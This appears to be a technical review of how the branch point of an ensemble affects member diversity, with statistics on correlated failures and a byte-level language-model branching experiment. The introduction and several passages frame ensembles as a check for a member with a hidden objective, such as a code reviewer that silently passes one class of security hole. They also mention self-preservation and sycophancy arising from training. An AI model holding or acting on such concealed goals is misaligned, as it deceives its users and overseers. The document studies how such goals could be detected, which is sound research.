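# Where to Branch an Ensemble: Fine-Tuned Copies, Separate Pretraining Runs, Different Architectures and Models from Separate Organizations

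## The training pipeline, four places to branch, and why shared history matters

An ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that receive the same question so that users can compare or combine their answers. People build ensembles mostly for accuracy, since the average of several imperfect predictions tends to beat a typical single one. They can also use an ensemble to check its members for problems. If one member has picked up a fault or an unintended goal that the others lack, its answers will differ from theirs on some inputs, and those differences show where to look. How well this check works depends on how much the members have in common, which depends largely on how much of their training they share.

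### How a model comes to be

A neural network consists of an architecture, which is a fixed scheme of calculations, and parameters, the adjustable numbers those calculations use. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them. A seed, the number given to the computer's random-number generator, determines the starting parameters and usually the order of the training data. Two runs with different seeds therefore start with different parameters and usually process the same data in a different order.

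Pretraining comes next and takes the longest. The training procedure runs the network on a corpus, a very large body of text or images, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network predicts the material better. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. During pretraining, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at a given moment.

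Fine-tuning is the shorter stage that turns a pretrained network into something people can use. It can include more prediction training, on examples of good answers, and training on rewards. In reward training, the network produces answers, a person or an automatic scorer grades them, and the update makes highly graded answers more likely. Fine-tuning can change every parameter, or it can leave the original parameters fixed and train only small added matrices, a method called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources.

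Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that both pretraining and training on rewards can leave a network with goals its designers never specified. A network that learns to imitate human text may also learn to imitate the goals of the people in it, including self-preservation. Training on rewards favors answers for their effect on whoever does the grading. As an alternative, they propose a predictor called Scientist AI, which is never rewarded for the consequences of its predictions. They cite sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a misalignment that current models already show. The paper argues that such goals are plausible but doesn't estimate how often they form. It also describes training as a draw from a very large space of possible networks. If that is right, one network may have a hidden objective that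 other networks trained for the same purpose lack.

### Where the members can part

The branch point is the stage of training after which two members no longer share updates. If two or more members continued training from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint is their shared ancestor.

The latest practical place to branch is after pretraining, when the builder copies one checkpoint several times and fine-tunes each copy separately. The copies then differ in their fine-tuning seed, in their examples or rewards, or perhaps only in their LoRA matrices. The builder can instead branch at the start by pretraining each model from new random parameters, changing only the seed or the corpus too. A new architecture normally also requires pretraining from scratch, since the parameters of one design do not fit into another. The remaining option is to use models built by separate organizations, which differ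 in data, design and fine-tuning all at once, with no single experimenter controlling the differences.

Ensemble members from separate pretraining runs, different architectures or separate organizations share no training updates. These options differ in how much else the members share, including the corpus, the design and the habits of the people who trained them. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, sort public models along these lines. Models that differ only in their seed are closest, followed by reruns with small changes to the recipe or corpus, and then by pairs such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, two generations of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of the more distant pairs still share early training, so a different name or design does not guarantee a separate history.

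A builder can also branch partway through pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that they could start fine-tuning an image classifier from earlier checkpoints of the pretraining run without losing accuracy on the new task. Branching later saves compute because the builder runs each shared update only once.

### What a comparison can and cannot reveal

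Suppose five models review code for security holes, and one of them has acquired the objective of letting a certain kind of hole through. It answers like the others on most code, but when the code contains that kind of hole, the other four raise a warning and it does not. Their disagreement is evidence that something is wrong. If all five are instead fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint that already had the objective, they all pass the code, and their agreement makes it look safe.

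Every ensemble member inherits what the network learned before the branch point. If the shared ancestor has parameters $w$, and separate training then changes them by $d_1$ in one member and $d_2$ in another, the two members end up at $w + d_1$ and $w + d_2$. Any behavior that comes from $w$ and that neither change disturbs is the same in both members, so it cannot show up as disagreement.

Two things complicate the rule. Later training can remove an inherited trait from some members but not others, which makes the trait visible. More importantly, members can share a trait that forms after the branch point. If two copies keep training against the same rewards, both may separately develop the same bad habit. Branching early therefore removes only one of the reasons members might share a fault.

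The classical literature on reliable software covers the extreme case of shared history, an exact copy. Engineers install a spare so that a machine can survive a broken part. But as the review *Modelling software design diversity* points out, a spare doesn't protect against a design fault, because an exact copy has the same fault and fails on the same input. Engineers therefore had separate teams write their own versions of the program.

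### Three ways to measure how alike two members are

One measure uses the parameters themselves. Training moves a network's parameters into a region where the loss is low. To find out whether two trained networks $A$ and $B$ ended in the same region, one can mix their parameters as $(1-\lambda)A + \lambda B$ and record the loss as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, which traces a straight line between them. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two ends. If the ends have losses of 0.30 and 0.32 and the worst mixture has 1.10, the barrier is 0.79. If the worst mixture has 0.33, the barrier is 0.02, which is practically zero, and the two networks lie in one loss basin, a region of parameter settings that all fit the data well and can be joined by a straight line without the fit getting worse.

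The line has to be straight because, as Neyshabur and colleagues note, earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between any two good solutions, so a test that allowed curves would put all good solutions in one basin. Along straight lines, they found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained image model, but a clear one between two networks trained on the task from random parameters, even when both runs began with the same random parameters. An identical starting point is therefore not enough. A stretch of shared training does appear to be enough, and it can be short. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes image networks that received their data in the same order up to a chosen moment and in separate orders afterwards. If that moment came late enough, which was still early in training, straight low-loss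 lines joined the finished networks.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), however, reports that fine-tuned copies of a pretrained language model may end up in a small set of basins instead of a single one, and that copies in the same basin tend to generalize to unfamiliar data in the same way.

The absence of a loss barrier between two networks is stronger evidence that they behave alike than a barrier is that they behave differently. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, moves it to a distant point in parameter space without changing the function it computes. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names two usual ways to get a straight low-loss line between networks, which are sharing an early stretch of training and explicitly realigning the neurons. Two networks with a barrier between them may therefore behave much alike, and the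 only way to tell is to compare their answers.

The second measure, spread, is computed from those answers as the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. Suppose the next word is "yes", and one member gives it probability 0.9 and the other 0.5. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. Pooling by simple averaging gives a probability of 0.7, with a loss of 0.357, so the spread is about 0.04. If both members had given "yes" a probability of only 0.1, each member and the pool would have a loss of 2.30, and the spread would be zero even though both members were badly wrong.

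Ravanbakhsh and colleagues turn this into an accounting identity. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of the pooled prediction, and $E$ the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer because text is partly unpredictable. Then

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E).$$

The left side is the avoidable error of a typical member. The first bracket on the right is the spread, the part of that error that shows up as disagreement between members. The second is the part that pooling does not remove, and it includes every error the members share. Networks of the same limited size can share errors because they are too small, even if they have no common ancestry. To compare ensembles of different sizes, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the spread of $S$ members by $S/(S-1)$, which doubles it for a pair. Dividing the spread of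 a branched ensemble by that of fully independent runs gives its retained share, which measures how much disagreement survives the shared training.

Spread has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it can rise while the individual members get worse. This happened when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty that pushed members apart, and the decline in the members cancelled most of the gain. Second, spread is an average over ordinary text, so an objective that matters on one input in a million will hardly change it.

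The third measure, error agreement, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models answer a thousand four-option questions, both are wrong on 120, and they choose the same wrong option on 72 of those. Their error agreement is 60%, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. Error agreement matters because a shared wrong answer leaves no disagreement for someone to investigate, unlike two different wrong answers.

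### How often two members fail together

All of this matters when estimating how often two members fail together. If each fails on 1% of inputs, we can't simply multiply the rates and conclude that both fail on 0.01% of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum. They were studying programs that separate teams write to one specification so that a majority vote can mask the bugs of any single version, but their argument doesn't depend on the members being programs.

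Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a member drawn at random fails on input $x$. Draw two members independently. On that one input both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The input is itself random, however, so one has to average over inputs, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E\,\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\theta.$$

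Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each member then fails 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, two members would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. The actual rate is $0.02 \times 0.25$, or 0.5%, which is fifty times higher, and nearly all of it is the variance of $\theta$. If one member fails, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 1% to 50%, because the input must be one of the hard ones.

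The variance vanishes only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Ignoring it can lead a designer to use far too few programs. In one of their examples, the average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand, and the majority vote must fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but with coincident errors it takes seventeen. On inputs where $\theta$ exceeds one half, adding members makes a majority vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee invented their distributions because they lacked data, but an experiment soon afterwards by Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats that experiment.

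The formula also quantifies the inheritance rule. For an ensemble, "a member drawn at random" means one run of whatever process produces members, so if that process starts from a shared checkpoint, $\theta$ describes only the descendants of that checkpoint. Suppose the checkpoint fails on 1% of inputs, and fine-tuning neither repairs these failures nor adds new ones. Then $\theta$ is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere, and two copies, or a hundred, fail together on 1% of inputs, as often as a single copy does. With an earlier branch point, $\theta$ can take values between 0 and 1, and joint failures become rarer than single ones. Some inputs are still harder than others, so $\theta$ still varies across inputs even for members with no common ancestor.

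A change of architecture or of organization offers something that a new seed cannot. If members come from two different processes, $A$ and $B$, the variance gives way to a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E\,\theta_A \cdot E\,\theta_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

If $A$ fails half the time on one 2% of inputs and $B$ fails half the time on a separate 2%, they never fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* treats a negative covariance as possible in principle but, at the time, impossible to justify for any real system. A more modest hope is that the covariance is smaller than the variance would have been. Even then, what happens to the members after they branch can undo some of the benefit. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, observe that some kinds of testing, such as running the versions side by side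 and comparing their outputs, improve each version but make the versions less diverse. Fine-tuning every member on the same data may well have a similar effect on networks.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

The same dependence sets a limit on what extra members add. Let each of $n$ members cast a vote that is right or wrong, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the votes of any two. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the short derivation. If each vote is right with probability $p$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and each pair of votes adds a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so the average of the votes has variance

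$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

Independent votes would give $p(1-p)/n$. The ensemble is therefore as steady as a smaller number of independent members, namely

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five members at $\rho = 0.6$ count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent members. Adding more members cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, which here is 1.67. The two formulas are connected because, for members drawn from one process, $\rho$ equals $\mathrm{Var}\,\theta$ divided by $p(1-p)$. In the example with $\theta = 0.5$ on 2% of inputs, $\rho$ is 0.49, so five such members would count as about 1.7.

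Measured values fall in the same range. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among the outputs of five language models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and scored them against the majority view of a hundred human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same quality.

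These figures concern ordinary mistakes, and the effective number describes how much steadier a vote becomes when more members join it. Exposing a hidden objective requires less, because one member without the objective, giving a different answer on the right input, is enough to raise the question. A group of models with a low effective number, which make errors on the same ambiguous sentences, might still contain such a member. But correlated errors do show that common influences have shaped the members, and an objective that arose from one of those influences would probably be common to them as well.

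## One small language model branched at four points in its training

Measuring a retained share requires training a parent model, a branch of it, and another model from scratch for comparison. Each further branch point needs another run. This would cost far too much at the size of a commercial language model, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used very small ones. Their models read text one byte at a time, roughly one character in English. They predict the next byte from 256 possibilities, whereas the models of Pythia, a public family of language models, predict the next token from about 50,000. With so few symbols, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) can work with fewer than a million parameters.

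They trained models of six sizes, from 0.79 million to 170 million parameters, each on 200 bytes of text per parameter, or about 34 billion bytes for the largest. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality.

### The parent, its branches and an independent run

At each size one run served as the parent. Its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, rose for 18 steps, stayed constant until the parent had trained on 160 bytes of text per parameter, and then fell steadily over the last 40 bytes per parameter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saved the parent after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter, which is 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of its training. From each checkpoint they trained a branch to the end. The branch started with the parent's parameters and the running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its updates,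 then trained on the same remaining text as the parent in a different order.

The independent run started with different random parameters and a different text order. New starting parameters alone would have produced most of its difference from the parent. In a separate check, changing the order as well added only about 4% to the spread.

The experiment uses a variant of the spread described earlier. Instead of averaging the members' probabilities, the pool averages their logarithms and rescales the result so that the probabilities again add up to one. For two members with predictions $q_1$ and $q_2$, the spread then works out as

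$$\rho = -\log \sum_y \sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next symbols, and one averages the result over many passages. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" can come next, and that one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The sum is $\sqrt{0.45} + \sqrt{0.05} = 0.894$, and the spread is 0.11. It is 0.11 whichever word actually follows. Simple averaging would give 0.04 if the word is "yes" and 0.29 if it is "no". Two members with identical predictions have a sum of 1 and a spread of zero under either method.

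### What the branches retained

The table gives the retained share at each size, measured on about half a million bytes of text held out from training. A value of 1.00 means a branch disagreed with its parent as much as the independent run did. The second column gives the spread of the independent pair in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Parameters (millions) | Independent spread | Branch after 1 byte per parameter | After 5 | After 25 | After 125 |
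|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 76.7 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2.65 | 60.7 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 6.29 | 51.2 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 21.2 | 43.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 50.3 | 40.0 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 170 | 34.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The earliest branches shared their parents' starting parameters and first half percent of training, but still disagreed with their parents about as much as an unrelated run would. At the smallest size, the branch disagreed slightly more than the independent run, which is probably noise. Sharing an eighth of the training reduced the disagreement by about a third, and sharing five eighths reduced it by between 62% and 75%.

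For the model with 2.65 million parameters, the parent and the independent run had an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte, and pooling their predictions lowered the loss to 1.512. Pooling the parent with its latest branch lowered it only to 1.535. The two finished models were equally good in both cases, but the late branch's predictions added little to the parent's.

In the column for the latest branches, the retained share rises with model size, from 0.25 at 2.65 million parameters to 0.38 at 170 million. This is because a tenfold increase in size lowers the spread of an independent pair by about 27% in these runs, but lowers the spread between a parent and its latest branch by only about 9%. The three earlier branch points show no such rise. If the difference in slope held over another thousandfold increase in size, the latest branches would retain nearly twice the share they do here, and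 late branching would be more worthwhile for large models than for small ones. But the trend rests on one pair of models at each of five sizes, which is weak evidence for such a long extrapolation.

### The fitted law

Let $b$ be the amount of text the parent had read at the branch point, $T$ the amount at the end of training, and $R$ the retained share. Scoring the same models on recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted

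$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

The left side is the share of the spread that the shared training removes. For a branch halfway through, $0.5^{0.445}$ is 0.735, and multiplying by 0.857 gives 0.63, so the pair loses about 63% of the spread of an independent pair. The formula gives a loss of 11% for a branch after 1% of training, 31% after 10%, 46% after 25% and 82% after 90%. On the held-out educational text the two constants are 0.846 and 0.467, which changes these figures very little.

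Since the exponent is close to one half, sharing four times as much training roughly doubles the loss of spread. Sharing early training therefore reduces the spread more than sharing an equal length of later training. Sharing the first tenth of the run removes 31% of the spread, while moving the branch point from 80% to 90% removes only about four percentage points more. Members have to branch within the first percent or so of training to be nearly independent. A pair that shares a fraction $f$ of its training saves $f/2$ of the compute of two full runs.

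A builder could also use the law to estimate how much two separate runs would disagree before training them. The builder would train one late branch, which takes little compute, measure its spread, and divide by the retained share from the formula. If a branch at 62.5% shows a spread of 10 units, the formula gives a retained share of 0.30 and an estimate of 33. But the measured shares at that branch point ran from 0.25 to 0.38, so the true figure could lie between 26 and 40. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have not validated the correction separately, and they point out that dividing by a small retained share magnifies any error in that share.

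### The unstable start of training

Before this experiment, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) had copied image classifiers partway through training to find out when the outcome of training becomes settled. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, they trained a parent for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random order of images and random alterations to them. They then ran the straight-line test on the finished copies, recording the classification error at 30 points. They counted the copies as having reached the same basin if the error rose by less than two percentage points above the average of the two ends.

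Copies made at the very start of training passed this test only for the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits. For all the others, the error partway along the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing, although both had begun from identical parameters. Copies made somewhat later did pass. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, passed when copied after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or 3% of training. VGG-16, a larger network on the same task, passed after 1.5%. Networks for ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, took longer. ResNet-50 needed 20% of its training and Inception-v3 needed 16%.

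Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, and this alone might explain why they end up together. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training every copy for the full number of steps, whatever its branch point, and restarting the learning-rate schedule. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the barriers were indistinguishable from before, so they depended on the parent's state at the branch point rather than the remaining training time. The language-model experiment has no such control. Its earliest branches had 199 bytes per parameter left to train on and its latest had 75, and some of the decline in retained share could come from that difference.

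Whether two networks share a basin is a separate question from how often they give the same answer. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured both in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, for parent networks and their copies, which they called children. They defined the distance between two classifiers as the fraction of test images on which the predicted labels differ, divided by the fraction expected if their errors were independent. For example, if two ten-class classifiers each get 8% of images wrong, independent errors would make them disagree on about 15.3% of images. If they actually disagree on 7.6%, their distance is about 0.5.

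With ResNet-20, the barrier between children fell to nearly zero when the copying took place two to three epochs (passes through the data) into the 200-epoch run, at most 1.5% of the way through. Children copied earlier ended in separate basins and gave very different answers. Those copied later ended in the same basin, and their answers were more alike the later the copying took place. The runs used a constant learning rate and continued until the distances stopped changing, so neither a falling learning rate nor a lack of time can explain the result. Children in the same basin still differed somewhat in their answers, though less than children in separate basins.

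Fort and colleagues also looked at what the network learns during those first epochs. They tracked its tangent kernel, a table that records, for every pair of inputs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The kernel changed quickly for the first few epochs and then slowly. They then trained a network normally up to some epoch and continued with a simplified, linear form of training that held the kernel fixed. Fixing the kernel at the random start gave poor results, but fixing it after three or four epochs made the error at least three times lower, and by epochs 30 to 90 the simplified training matched the full 200 epochs of normal training. Much of what the network uses to tell images apart is therefore in place early, and two copies made after that point both inherit it, which would explain why they make many of the same mistakes.

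*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process geometrically. It compares training to two walkers coming down a mountain in fog. If they lose each other near the top, they may finish with the mountain between them, but if they part lower down, at most a small ridge separates them. In the ResNet-20 runs, copies made at the start had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout training. Copies made after an epoch or two went down together for a while, then developed a lower ridge within 10 to 20 epochs that stayed until the end. Copies made at epoch 15 had only a bump between them.

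Singh and colleagues also derive an estimate of the barrier's height. At a finished network the slope of the loss is zero, so for small moves away from it the loss rises with the square of the distance. Expanding the loss around both ends of the line in this way and combining the two expansions gives, when the curvature is similar at both ends,

$$B(\lambda) \approx \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

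where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets of final parameters, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature, and $\lambda$ is the position on the line. The barrier is highest in the middle, where it equals an eighth of $\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$, and doubling the distance between the networks makes it four times as high. In their tests the estimate came out at roughly the right size, even for networks far enough apart that the expansion need not hold. On this account a basin is a matter of degree. As the branch point moves later, the copies finish closer together, and the barrier shrinks until it is too small to notice.

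All of these experiments let random noise act on the copies for the rest of their training, so they don't show how much noise it takes to separate them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise by giving both copies of a network the same data in the same order, and slightly changed the parameters of one copy at a chosen moment. For a ResNet-20 at the start of training, changing a single parameter was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. The same change half a percent of the way into training had much less effect, and from halfway on only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the original random parameters, produced any barrier. Stability thus keeps growing long after ordinary training noise stops separating the copies.

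They also checked whether the two networks differed only in the order of their neurons. Realigning the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned to compute different things, though they can't rule out that a better alignment method would find a match. Longer learning-rate warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network each made training steadier, but even a wide network with a long warm-up diverged when they disturbed it at the start. In most of their settings, pooling the disturbed and undisturbed copies gave higher accuracy the more their internal representations differed. One exception was a set of image transformers fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint.

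This sensitivity helps to explain the first column of retained shares in the table. At the start of training, almost any difference in the starting parameters or the data order is enough to send two runs to different solutions. The byte-level branches that split off after half a percent of training differed only in data order, but while models are still in the unstable phase, a new data order separates them nearly as well as a fresh start.

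In the later columns, the byte-level models that branched at 12.5% of training still retained about two thirds of their spread, although the image networks reached a common basin after somewhere between 1.5% and 20% of training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured predictions and parameters, which don't establish whether the byte-level pairs shared a basin. If they did, copies in one basin can still disagree a good deal, as the children in the image experiments did. Four branch points are also too few to distinguish a smooth decline in spread from one with a sudden drop somewhere between 12.5% and 62.5%.

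### How alike the final parameters are

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also computed the correlation between the parameters of the finished parent and those of each finished branch, matched one to one. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.58, depending on model size, for branches that left after one byte per parameter, and between 0.94 and 0.97 for those that left after 125 bytes. Later branching gave a higher correlation at every size, so someone with the parameters of two related models can roughly estimate how late they separated without running either.

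A few groups of parameters with large values can dominate a correlation like this. Leaving out the layers that convert bytes into the network's internal signals and back, along with some scaling factors, lowered the figures for the earliest branches to between 0.15 and 0.22, while those for the latest stayed above 0.91. The size of the correlation therefore depends on which parameters are counted, but it rises with later branch points either way. Pairs with correlations of 0.94 or above still had a quarter to more than a third of the disagreement of independent runs, so a high correlation does not mean that two models are interchangeable.

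### Cheaper branches and a penalty for agreement

A builder who wants to save still more can switch to LoRA after the branch point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by freezing each parent after 125 bytes of training text per parameter, then training two sets of LoRA matrices on the remaining text with different seeds and data orders. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The rank, which is the width of the thin side, limits how many independent directions the addition can change. The team tried ranks from 8 to half the width of the network.

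The two LoRA members had 9% to 18% of the spread of an independent pair, two to four times less than full branches from the same checkpoints, which had 25% to 38% at these sizes. Raising the rank improved the individual models at every size but increased the spread only in the larger ones, and even the highest rank gave less than half the spread of a full branch. The LoRA members were also worse predictors, and pooling the two still gave a higher loss than a single full continuation.

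Part of the gap may come from the training method. The full branches kept the parent's optimizer, while the LoRA matrices started with a fresh one, at a learning rate that the experimenters chose on the smallest of these models and did not retune for the larger ones. The experimenters also note that other researchers have reported good diversity from LoRA ensembles in classification. That work compared the LoRA ensembles with fine-tuned copies of one shared network, which are already alike, so LoRA looks better than it would against separate pretraining runs.

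The lost spread might seem recoverable by rewarding the branch for disagreeing with its parent. For a branch that left at 125 bytes per parameter, the modified training objective was

$$J = L_{\text{branch}} - 2\lambda\rho,$$

where $L_{\text{branch}}$ is the branch's ordinary loss, $\rho$ is its spread against the parent, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. The parent trained as usual. At $\lambda = 1$, across four model sizes, the spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former value. But the average loss of the two members rose as well, and this cancelled between 93% and 106% of the extra spread. At the size they tested most closely, the penalized pair still had only about two thirds of the spread of independent runs, and a higher loss.

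A reward at half the strength raised the spread by 47.5% but improved the pooled prediction by less than a thousandth of a bit per byte. Most of the extra disagreement came from the branch's predictions getting worse. This is a poor trade for someone using an ensemble to find faults, because disagreement caused by one member getting worse at ordinary text only produces false alarms. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested only average performance, though, and a penalty might do better if it were applied only to unusual inputs.

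### Limits of the experiment

Every cell in the table of retained shares comes from one parent and one branch, and all four shares in a row use the same independent spread as their denominator. If that one independent run was unusual, all four shares shift together. The published error on the exponent reflects how well the curve fits the points and gives little indication of what would happen if someone repeated the training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also left the 2.65-million-parameter model out of a separate study of spread because its training runs behaved oddly, but kept it in the branching fit, where it has the lowest share at three of the four branch points.

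The formula fails at $b = T$, where it leaves two members with 14% of the spread, although members that share all their training are the same model and have none. It is untested at the other end, because nobody ran a branch that shared the starting parameters but no training. Checks at shorter training lengths also suggest that the retained share depends on the branch point and the training length separately, not only on their ratio, so branching halfway through a much longer run may not lose 63% of the spread.

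The largest of these models has 170 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, a public model that appears elsewhere in the same paper. The experiment also stops at the end of pretraining. Its latest branches split off at 62.5% and continued training on the same kind of text, whereas fine-tuned copies of a finished model split at the very end and then train on something else. With fine-tuned copies, branching later may not even make the models more alike. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, on two tests of reasoning about pairs of sentences, the barriers between copies were largest when the copies came from the most heavily pretrained checkpoint.

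The biggest limit on applying these results to hidden objectives is the measure itself. A retained share of 1 means that a pair disagrees as much as two separate runs with the same architecture, training recipe and text, and such runs can share many faults. The share is also an average over ordinary next-byte predictions. If a parent acquires a hidden objective in the first 10% of its training and never loses it, a branch that leaves at 12.5% will inherit the objective in full, even though the pair retains about two thirds of its spread. If the objective instead arises by chance in the last tenth of the parent's run, a branch that left at 62.5% can avoid it entirely, although that pair retains only about 30%.

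## Fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained checkpoint

Builders often branch at a finished checkpoint because it saves compute, and sometimes they have no other choice. *Ex Uno Pluria* (Nam and Lee, 2024) points out that companies that pretrain large models usually release only one copy. The law fitted to the byte-level models covers only branching during pretraining, so it does not predict how far fine-tuned copies drift apart.

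### Why the copies stay close

Neyshabur and colleagues gave the first clear account of the shared basin. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick sketches from the DomainNet collection. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each task from random parameters. On clip art, two fine-tuned copies finished 178 units apart in parameter space, while two networks trained from scratch finished 822 apart. The gap was much smaller on X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

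Each clip-art copy had moved about 157 units from the checkpoint. If the changes $d_1$ and $d_2$ had nothing to do with each other, they would be almost perpendicular, as random directions are in a space of millions of dimensions, and the copies would end up $157\sqrt{2}$, or 222, units apart. For two changes of equal length $r$ at an angle $\phi$,

$$|d_1 - d_2|^2 = 2r^2(1-\cos\phi),$$

and the measured distance of 178 gives a cosine of about 0.36. The copies therefore moved partly in the same direction. Some of what they have in common comes from the checkpoint, and some comes from fine-tuning on the same images.

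The fine-tuned copies were also alike internally. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the internal signals that two networks produce for the same inputs, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. In a middle stage of the X-ray networks, two fine-tuned copies scored 0.61, while two networks trained from scratch scored 0.0004. The copies' score fell to 0.16 in the last stage, so most of the difference between them lies near the output. The copies also made similar mistakes.

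The short distance helps explain why no barrier separates the copies. Singh and colleagues estimate that a barrier grows with the square of the distance, so copies 4.6 times closer together would have a barrier about 21 times lower if the curvature were the same. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods that average the parameters of several models, relies on a similar bound.

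Later authors sometimes overgeneralize the finding. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) restates it as a theorem and derives from it that the straight line between any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint has low loss. But the proof assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The original result was also an observation about image classifiers.

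### Searching the basin with StarSSE

If all the copies lie in one basin, a builder can still try to spread them out within it. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They used ResNet-50 image classifiers from ten separate ImageNet pretraining runs, five with labels and five without. The target tasks were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SUN-397, which contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene.

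One study compared five copies of one checkpoint, fine-tuned with different seeds, with five networks that each started from a different checkpoint. It also tested snapshot ensembling, an older method that trains members in sequence. This method fine-tunes one network, raises the learning rate to push it away from where it settled, lowers the rate again, saves the result as the next member, and repeats. Each cycle took the network farther from the checkpoint. Accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum while accuracy on new images fell, so the later members were overfitting.

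Their own method, StarSSE, replaces the chain with a star:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint in the ordinary way. This is the first member.
2. Make several copies of that finished network.
3. Train each copy separately for one more cycle, starting at a raised learning rate and lowering it along a cosine curve.
4. Average the predictions of all the members, including the first.

Every later member is then only one cycle away from a good solution, however many members there are. The extra cycle can also use a higher learning rate than would suit the first fine-tuning, which makes the members more diverse. The table gives the percentage of test images that five-member ensembles classified correctly, with the best settings for StarSSE.

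| Pretraining | Target task | Copies of one checkpoint | StarSSE | Separate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.39 | 97.69 |
| With labels | SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.20 | 64.65 |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 87.63 | 88.10 |
| Without labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.06 | 98.14 |
| Without labels | SUN-397 | 65.77 | 66.37 | 67.04 |

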